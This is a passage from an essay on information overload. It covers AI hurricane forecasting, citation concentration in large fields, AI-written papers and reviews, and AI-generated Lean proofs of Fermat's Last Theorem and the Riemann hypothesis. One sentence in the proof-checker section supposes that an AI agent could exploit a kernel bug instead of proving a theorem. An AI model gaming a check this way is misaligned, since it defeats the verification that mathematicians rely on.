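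Specialists also contribute knowledge. Dan Brown, an operations chief at the NHC, pointed out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a comparison of recent AI models, found that they can beat conventional models at predicting a storm's location but still make systematic errors about its strength. When Alet and colleagues added their model to the averages that NHC forecasters use as a starting point, track errors fell by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%.

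### What better forecasts are worth

Alet and colleagues also estimated the value of their forecasts to someone deciding whether to pay for protection, like the shopkeeper in the earlier example. They measured relative economic value, the share of a perfect forecast's benefit that a real forecast delivers. (The shopkeeper's forecast with a 10% error rate was worth 10.20 out of a possible 14, or 73%.) The AI model scored higher than the leading global model for every ratio of protection cost to potential loss.

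More scenarios helped most where protection was cheap relative to the possible loss. If protection costs a thousandth of that loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. But with 50 scenarios, the smallest chance above zero that a forecast can show is 2%, so many risks worth insuring against may appear as zero. For someone who can buy protection at that price, forecasts from 1,000 scenarios seven days ahead were more valuable than forecasts from 50 scenarios five days ahead. However, the calculation assumes that people act on the probabilities exactly as they should, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

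Molina and Rudik reconstructed the official forecasts for all 31 hurricanes that hit the mainland United States from 2005 to 2022, and compared them county by county with the actual winds, the damage and FEMA's spending. Counties with a forecast of winds above 30 metres per second (67 mph) received $36 million more for emergency protection than counties where forecasters expected almost no wind. Counties with a forecast of 20 to 25 metres per second received only about $4 million more. FEMA's records do not include the dates of the work, so some of this money may have paid for rescues after the storm. But the spending did not vary with forecast errors that became apparent only after landfall, which suggests that most of it was based on the forecast.

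To test whether spending on protection worked, Molina and Rudik compared counties that had similar winds and rain but different forecast errors. Where the forecast wind speed was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, damage was about $220 million higher than with an accurate forecast, and the federal cost of recovery was about $20 million higher. Errors that large occurred in about 1.7% of cases. Counties with the same weather should suffer similar damage unless people in some were better prepared, so this is unusually direct evidence that people use forecasts.

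In 2007, after two terrible hurricane seasons, the government set up a programme to improve forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed, which had been shrinking by about 0.4% a year, then shrank by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik calculated that this faster progress reduced the total cost of the 26 later hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane and roughly $52 billion overall. The programme spent about $250 million between 2009 and 2019, though better satellites and other work outside it also contributed to the savings.

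The dollar figure is uncertain. The 2024 version of Molina and Rudik's paper, which examined major hurricanes, estimated the saving at $5 billion per hurricane. In surveys, households in at-risk areas value recent improvements at only about $300 million a year in total, less than a tenth of what the $2 billion estimate implies. People may not notice that better forecasts reduced the damage from a disaster, and they have little reason to count savings to the government. The data end in 2022, so none of these figures includes the gains from AI.

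### Diminishing returns

Molina and Rudik's formula for valuing further improvements has an awkward consequence for P2:

value of a small reduction in σ = 2 × β × σ × (the reduction)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the wind forecast, a measure of how far off it typically is. β is the extra damage and recovery cost for each additional unit of squared error, about $5.5 million in a county with hurricane-force winds. The average σ in the data was 1.4 metres per second. If β stays constant, halving σ to 0.7 saves such a county about $8.1 million per hurricane. Halving it again saves $2.0 million, and eliminating the remaining error would save less than $0.7 million.

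Each halving is therefore worth a quarter as much as the one before, so the gains shrink even faster than the shopkeeper's did. Hurricane forecasts are good evidence that more information improves decisions. But if this formula is right, they are also evidence against P2, which requires additions to keep their value.

New options could slow the decline. Emergency crews can deliver a generator to a hospital at short notice, but they need longer to build a temporary levee. The levee, like the shopkeeper's truck and warehouse, may become possible with an extra day of reliable warning. The formula is based on how people responded in the past, so it would leave out that benefit.

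### Roads, shelters and trust

People often leave when officials tell them to. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (2016), Shih-Kai Huang, Michael Lindell and Carla Prater combined 49 studies of evacuation decisions. Official warnings consistently made people more likely to leave, as did living in a mobile home or a high-risk area and seeing others leave. Characteristics such as age and income mattered less. But some people stay even when ordered to leave. As Isaias approached Navarre Beach in Florida, some homeowners left and others stayed, according to WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026).

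Whether a better forecast helps people evacuate depends on what is stopping them. Suppose 60,000 cars must leave an area on roads that can carry 1,500 an hour, so a full evacuation takes 40 hours. If officials can give a reliable warning only 36 hours before the storm arrives, the last 6,000 cars will not get out in time. A more accurate forecast 12 hours ahead would not help them, but an extra day of reliable warning would let them all leave, provided people leave when told. A family without a car or a place in a shelter might gain nothing from either improvement.

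More accurate forecasts can also reduce evacuation traffic, because fewer people leave unnecessarily. In September 2005 more than two million people fled the Houston area before Hurricane Rita, and dozens died during the evacuation, many after long delays in extreme heat. The storm came ashore farther east. A better track forecast might have kept many of those people at home and left the roads to people in more danger.

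Trust in forecasts is harder to measure. Molina and Rudik found that forecasts that overestimated wind speed slightly reduced damage, but they warn against deliberate exaggeration because people might stop obeying. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened them in the same summer, and found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on how people responded to the later one. Insurance may matter too, since a fully insured household has less reason to pay for shutters.

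Officials had ordered evacuations in seven counties along Florida's Gulf coast by 8 October, the day before Isaias made landfall (Wood, 2026, *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties*). Florida's governor later confirmed six deaths (Rohrer, 2026, *The Panhandle continues to recover from Isaias as more deaths are reported*). To show that the AI forecast saved lives, researchers would need evidence that officials or residents acted differently because of it, which the model's small track error does not provide.

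### Why officials can use this information

Coastal officials face the same decision every few years, and they already know the form the forecast takes. The NHC warns of a hurricane when it expects winds of at least 74 mph, typically within 36 hours, so nobody has to debate during the emergency what counts as dangerous. FEMA's Hurricane Liaison Team connects local and federal officials with the NHC's scientists and helps them interpret the forecast. The officials who receive the forecast are responsible for acting on it and have the money and staff to do so.

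Forecasters also learn within days whether they were right. The NHC began using AI models in late June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the averages that guide its official forecasts. Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands how the model predicts so accurately from such coarse data. Forecasters could still adopt it because they could compare its predictions with a season of real storms.

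Forecasts for a whole hurricane season lack most of these advantages. They come out once a year, and a county cannot order an evacuation based on a forecast of a busy season. Molina and Rudik cite research from 2024 suggesting that even options traders, who are paid to use such information, do not factor these forecasts into their prices. Seasonal forecasts are also much less specific about where a storm will strike, so the traders may be right to ignore them.

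## The growth of the scientific literature

Unlike a hurricane forecast, a new paper seldom requires a particular person to decide something by a particular day, and it can take years to find out whether its claims are right. Bush suspected in 1945 that scientists were losing important results among trivial ones, but he had no measurements. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) measured whether a field that publishes more papers makes faster progress, and concluded that a very large field may get stuck on its old ideas.

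Johan Chu and James Evans studied about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, using the Web of Science, a database that sorts academic papers into 241 subjects. They treated each subject in each year as a separate case, so they could compare small fields with large ones, and compare years when a field had few papers with years when it had many.

### How attention shifts as a field grows

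In larger fields, a few established papers receive much more of the attention. The table shows how citations in electrical and electronic engineering shifted as the field grew.

| Papers published in the year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
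| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field every year and measured how closely each ranking matched the next, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The match rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers receive as many new citations each year as they did the year before. Papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer each year, so their annual citations halve in less than four years.

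A new paper in a large field is less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%. In 1980, a successful paper in a field of 1,000 papers typically took nine years to get there, as researchers gradually found it through the references in one another's work. In a field of 100,000 papers, it took less than a year, which is too fast for gradual discovery through references.

Chu and Evans also looked for papers that changed their field's direction. They used a paper's disruption score, which is based on how many later papers fall into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (a), those that cite both the paper and its references (b), and those that cite only its references (c).

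disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A positive score means that more later researchers cited the new paper instead of the older work than cited both. About 49% of papers have a positive score in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% do in a field that publishes 100,000. The share of papers with a score in the top 5% overall falls even faster as fields grow.

| Papers published in the year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
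|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column, the product of the other two, shows that a field with a hundred times as many papers still produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. That supports the weaker premise that more information brings some improvement, but it counts against P2, because the difference of 90,000 papers between the last two rows adds only 240 highly disruptive ones.

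### Overloaded readers and other explanations

Chu and Evans think that researchers with too much to read sort papers by their relation to work they already know, instead of judging each on its merits. Papers that fit no familiar category, the kind Bush worried about, are then harder to publish and less likely to find readers. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of well-known papers, which adds to those papers' citations.

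They also compare new ideas to grains of sand falling on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides run into one another and none gets far. Similarly, if hundreds of new ideas compete at once, too few researchers may gather around any one of them for it to spread through the field.

The data cannot prove that overload is the cause. Fields usually grow as they age, and an older field might settle on a few central papers because its researchers have worked out which ones matter. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore compared each field with itself and allowed for the passage of time. In this comparison, a tenfold increase in papers raised the match between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing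 did. The original rise from 0.25 to 0.74 was almost 0.25 per tenfold increase, so the stricter comparison removes well over half of it.

Chance could explain some of what remains. In a small field, the 49th-ranked paper may receive five citations in a year and the 50th four, so two extra citations for the 50th would reverse their order. In a large field, where they might receive 500 and 400, chance is unlikely to reverse it. Rankings would therefore look more stable in large fields even if researchers in every field read the same way.

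The disruption score has a similar weakness. Suppose that ten later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and 88 cite only the references. The score is (10 − 2)/100, or 0.08, well above the 0.0256 that Chu and Evans required for a highly disruptive paper. If the field grows until 880 papers cite only the references, and nothing else changes, the score falls below 0.01, even though just as many researchers have taken up the new idea.

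Scientists' career concerns may affect a field's progress as much as how much they can read. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), finds the hypothesis plausible but argues that success in large fields depends more on social dynamics than on insight. Its two examples of breakthroughs that spread quickly anyway are the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Small laboratories could check for themselves that these worked, as hurricane forecasters could with AI models.

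The best evidence for overload comes from researchers who learned their subject when it was small. Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that when the field was ten times larger, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the most-cited 1%. Experienced researchers changed their habits too, but this seems to explain only part of the increase in that group's share of all citations, which rose by eight percentage points with a tenfold increase in the field's size.

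Citations also measure attention, which is different from knowledge. The paper that had topped molecular biology's citation list every year since 1982 was published in 1976 and describes a method for measuring protein. Chu and Evans concede that the field is hardly stagnant. Biologists who cite the paper are using a standard tool, and they need to know little about its origins.

### The burden of knowledge

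Researchers have to absorb old results as well as new ones. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones observes that nobody is born at the frontier of a field. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs. As knowledge accumulates, the climb gets longer. New inventors can train for more years, leaving fewer for inventing, or learn a narrower subject and rely on others for the rest.

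Jones looked for both responses in US patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents.

If the burden of knowledge is the cause, the effects should be stronger in fields that build on more earlier work. Jones estimated how much earlier work each patent built on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more of these direct and indirect citations had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet inventors in nearly every field obtained their first patent at about 29.

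Jones explains this with a model in which the amount a person must learn is

breadth of expertise × depth of knowledge in the field.

If one field required much more training for the same income, people would choose another, so training takes about equally long in every field, and people in deeper fields specialise more. If depth doubles while training stays the same, each person covers half as much of the field. A product that needed four specialists would then need eight, and the number of pairs who may have to explain their work to each other would rise from 6 to 28.

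The microprocessor is one of Jones's examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did. Such a team can use more knowledge than any one member has, but its members spend more of their attention on coordination.

New theories could lighten the burden by replacing old ones. But *against the burden of knowledge* includes the objection that students still learn Newton's mechanics after Einstein, and that anyone developing a new model must master the old one to explain why theirs is better.

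### Are ideas harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured what research achieves for the effort that goes into it. (This Jones is Charles Jones, another economist.) They start from an identity:

economic growth = number of researchers × research productivity

The number of researchers has risen greatly while economic growth has not, so research productivity must have fallen. To keep up with Moore's law, the chip industry needs more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes an estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time just to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Over a century, that would mean about 200 times as much research.

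Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether this is the right way to define "harder", since the measure is based on proportional growth. Suppose 100 researchers add 10 units of knowledge a year to a stock of 100, a growth rate of 10%. When the stock reaches 1,000, the same 10 units are growth of only 1%. By this definition, research productivity has fallen by 90%, although the researchers discover as much each year as before.

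Research productivity in this sense also falls continually in Kurzweil's model, where progress remains exponential only because computing power grows exponentially. Falling productivity is therefore compatible with a singularity in which machines do the research and their number keeps multiplying. It is a serious problem for a singularity that relies on human researchers, because their number cannot double every 13 years for long.

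If every researcher could instantly read, understand and remember everything, the burden of knowledge that Jones describes would disappear, because training would take no time. The shortcuts that Chu and Evans attribute to overloaded readers would also disappear, though new ideas might still compete for researchers' working time. Some of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured would probably remain. The easiest discoveries may have come first, which economists call "fishing out", and, as Kelly argued, later ones may need slower or more expensive experiments.

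National growth figures can't be used to separate these causes, because in Jones's model the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as fishing out. His patent data are more useful because they show that inventors have become more specialised, which a shortage of good ideas would not by itself explain. The burden of knowledge therefore seems to be real, but we can't determine from these data how much of the decline in research productivity it causes.

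### AI writes more papers

Language models have made papers much easier to write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined 2.1 million papers posted online as preprints, usually before peer review, between January 2018 and June 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues used software to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, then compared each author's output before and after their first such abstract with the output of similar authors who had none.

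Authors who adopted AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which specialises in social science. The increase reached 89% among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. These figures may exaggerate AI's effect. The software can identify someone as an AI user only when that person posts a paper, so the adoption date it records is more likely to fall in a productive period.

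Good writing used to help editors guess which papers deserved attention. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Editors have therefore lost an easy, rough filter just as they receive more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt many of the researchers whom AI has helped most.

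But AI also seems to help researchers read more widely. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, compared with those who came from Google. Authors who adopted AI became about 12% more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and no more famous. These changes are small, but they go against the concentration on established papers that Chu and Evans found.

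Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. Their study, which *Nature* published in 2026, includes 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences since 1980. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. To measure breadth, they used a language model to place papers on a map of topics, with similar papers close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.6% less of the map than samples of other papers. Researchers who built on the same paper also cited one another 22% less if that paper had used AI.

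Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI needs data, so researchers who use it crowd into subjects where data are plentiful. Some crowding is useful because more people check the same result. Hao and colleagues also admit that they cannot fully show that AI caused the differences.

Both studies could be right. Most of the AI papers in the *Nature* study used older techniques for analysing data, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues studied people who used chatbots to write and search. A chemist can also read more widely and still choose the same data-rich topic as everyone else.

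### Too many papers to review

The first NeurIPS conference, in 1987, published 90 papers. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report 7,896 papers in this year's main track, more than at either of the other two major machine learning conferences. Spending ten minutes on each paper would take about 33 working weeks.

Reviewers have to read the rejected papers too. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, about one per submission, so if each paper receives four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four. ICLR, another of the three conferences, has grown faster, from 7,243 submissions in 2024 to 19,809 in 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

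Most reviewers are also authors, so the supply of reviewers grows when more people write papers but not when each person writes more of them. Some reviewers have responded by delegating the work to AI. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. AI can also help reviewers without replacing them. In an experiment at ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to randomly chosen reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews.

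Moderators have to check submissions to preprint servers, even though these servers do not use full peer review. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions thus doubled in eight years, then almost doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

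Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. A year earlier, it began requiring peer review before accepting review articles and position papers in computer science.

Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Avasthi argues that someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can get from a question to a result in days instead of months. The new rule still allows 24 papers a year, far more than most scientists write. But it treats a careful researcher with many results the same as someone who submits many careless papers, because telling them apart would take attention that moderators lack.

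Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes the analogy that companies and funders using AI to speed up science are adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the tollbooth. This is Amdahl's law again, but the analogy doesn't address whether AI could also speed up the tollbooth.

### AI reads the literature

In medicine, AI has already done some of this work well. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Christian Cao and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system called otto-SR. A systematic review finds and combines all the studies on a medical question, which usually takes people more than a year. In the tests, otto-SR identified 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers working in pairs. It also extracted data more accurately.

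Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews. This took two days, and they estimated that people would have needed about 12 years of work. The system typically found two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. A result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in a third.

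Such a system meets Simon's condition, but the original Cochrane reviewers had already chosen the questions and decided which kinds of study to include. Doctors must also decide whether a changed result should alter how they treat patients, and they would face many more of these decisions if new reviews took only days.

AI can also connect results that nobody has put together. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent years investigating how a type of parasitic DNA spreads between species of bacteria. In 2025, Google tested its AI "co-scientist" on this question. The team had found the answer in the laboratory but had not yet published it. Within two days, the system suggested the same answer, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to enter new hosts. Penadés said that the pieces were already in the literature and that the system had put them together. Bush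 hoped better tools would give this kind of help, although the researchers had chosen the question and only their experiments showed that the suggestion was right.

Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, handled more of the process (Ghareeb et al., 2025). Researchers used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish. Robin then analysed the results and proposed further experiments, which led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma.

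Robin did most of the reading and much of the reasoning, while people did the laboratory work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but it cannot yet establish from published papers whether ripasudil will save anyone's sight. That will take trials in patients, which faster reading cannot shorten because patients' eyesight may take several years to deteriorate.

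## Computer-checked proofs and the mathematicians who must understand them

A new theorem, unlike a new drug, doesn't need clinical trials. Once someone has a complete proof, people only have to check that it is correct and understand why it works. Referees used to do both at once by reading the proof. In 2026, computers took over most of the checking for some of the longest and hardest proofs in mathematics, but people still had to understand them.

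### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He had reduced the problem to thousands of cases and used computers to work through them, so the proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer code and data.

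The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all of it, and the editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they had "run out of energy". The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

Hales had a computer check every step instead. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, settling the question the referees had left open. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the work took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines.

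Referees can also struggle with much shorter proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof in 1993, but it contained an error, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor. Bailey (2026) reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the final version was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

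### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can cite in a new proof.

For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some integer, so the two numbers can be written as 2j and 2k, where j and k are integers. Their sum is 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is twice the integer j + k. A person accepts this proof at a glance. Lean requires a valid reason for each step, including the rule that 2j + 2k equals 2(j + k), which the author can cite from the library. If one reason is missing, Lean rejects the proof.

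A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final checking. A referee has to read every line of an ordinary proof because any line might contain a mistake, but doesn't have to if the kernel has accepted the proof. The theorem is then true, even if the proof is ten million lines long and was written by an AI system that nobody trusts.

This depends on the kernel being correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless asked. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

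### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People must check that this statement is the one they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. His two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

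That mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The formal statement may also cover less than the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

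How much people have to read depends on the definitions behind the statement. Experts had already read those for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement for Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that the company Axiom Math had proved it.

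This is better evidence than it sounds. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were so broad that it put groups on the list that don't belong there, the theorem would be easier to prove. Only someone who reads the definitions can rule that out.

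### Three proofs in three months

Three announcements in the autumn of 2026 showed how fast AI could now produce checked proofs.

| Theorem | Announced | Lines of Lean | Time taken | Earlier human proof | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 4 September | 13.4 million | 11 days | 129 pages, plus the work it relied on | A researcher began the project, and the AI worked largely on its own |
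| Classification of finite simple groups | 26 October | 43.1 million | 24 days | About 15,000 pages | Staff directed dozens of AI agents |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 17 million | – | None | A mathematician worked with the AI |

The first two projects both formalised proofs that people had already written. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard had a £1 million grant to formalise much of the same theorem over five years. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's theorem from Anthropic's work, since he had already been 99.9% sure of the proof. He was excited because the same method could check new research and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" without proving them.

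The second project, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, shows why that matters. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original classification, in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy points at which the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) concludes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, therefore proves it by a different route. The contributor list names 31 people, so the work was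 not fully automated, but they did not have to reread the 15,000 pages line by line.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a different kind of achievement, because nobody had done it before. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as Lean code without an ordinary paper. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs.

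Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded on the day of the release that all 175,187 files had compiled and passed through Lean's kernel. An independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Volunteers had put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The referees of Hales's proof had spent about four years on it without becoming as certain.

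The proof's length therefore hardly mattered any more for checking it. The arrangement also meets Simon's condition, because a referee now reads only the statement and the definitions it depends on, instead of the whole proof.

### A true theorem that nobody understands

Experts could not follow the outline that Alpöge published with the code. One told Quanta Magazine that it seemed to be the work of "an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

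Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke and said the real length was 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). A mathematician who read ten pages every working day would need about 24 years to finish the shorter version. Alpöge suspects that most of the text is unnecessary.

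In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof arose because mathematicians also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

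Thurston had seen what can happen when results arrive faster than people can absorb them. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were hard for outsiders to follow, and within a few years most people had left the field. Some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although he thought plenty of interesting work remained. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and many of them later proved theorems of their own.

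This is only one man's account of his own field, but it counts against the effective-use assumption, because a faster supply of results led other people to do less with them. An AI system that can produce hundreds of papers in a month could discourage researchers in many fields at once.

McBurnett quotes a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, called for mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and refereeing them. He thought the most valuable part was finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

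De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight, so Alpöge's code does not qualify. They admit that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. By their standard, a slightly faulty argument that teaches people something could have a better claim to be a proof than a flawless one that nobody can follow. It is reasonable to want insight from mathematics, but whether the code meets their standard does not affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

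Other mathematicians put more weight on certainty. Hales cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how he uses AI and Lean to improve his research, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. Formal proofs, which Thurston dismissed in 1994 as "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", are clearly no longer out of reach.

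Both sides can be right because people use theorems in different ways, and some need only to know that a theorem is true. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that is certain to be fast and correct if a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Yates notes that Alpöge announced a proof of the broader version too. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, the test needs to try only about 106,000 values to prove that a 100-digit number is prime. A programmer can rely on that guarantee without reading any of the 17 million lines. The practical gain is small, since programmers already had other good tests, but mathematicians have written many papers that assume some form of the hypothesis, and the conclusions of those papers no longer depend on an unproven assumption.

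Someone who hopes to solve a related problem needs to know how a theorem was proved as well as that it is true. Progress here is still limited by how much people can understand, although machines may be able to help. When AI formalised the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, the first version had about 500,000 lines, which were later pruned to about 200,000. Lean can check each shortened version automatically, so shortening a proof is safer than relying on the medical advice that patients and doctors found hard to judge. Lean can't check an explanation in English, and someone still has to understand it.

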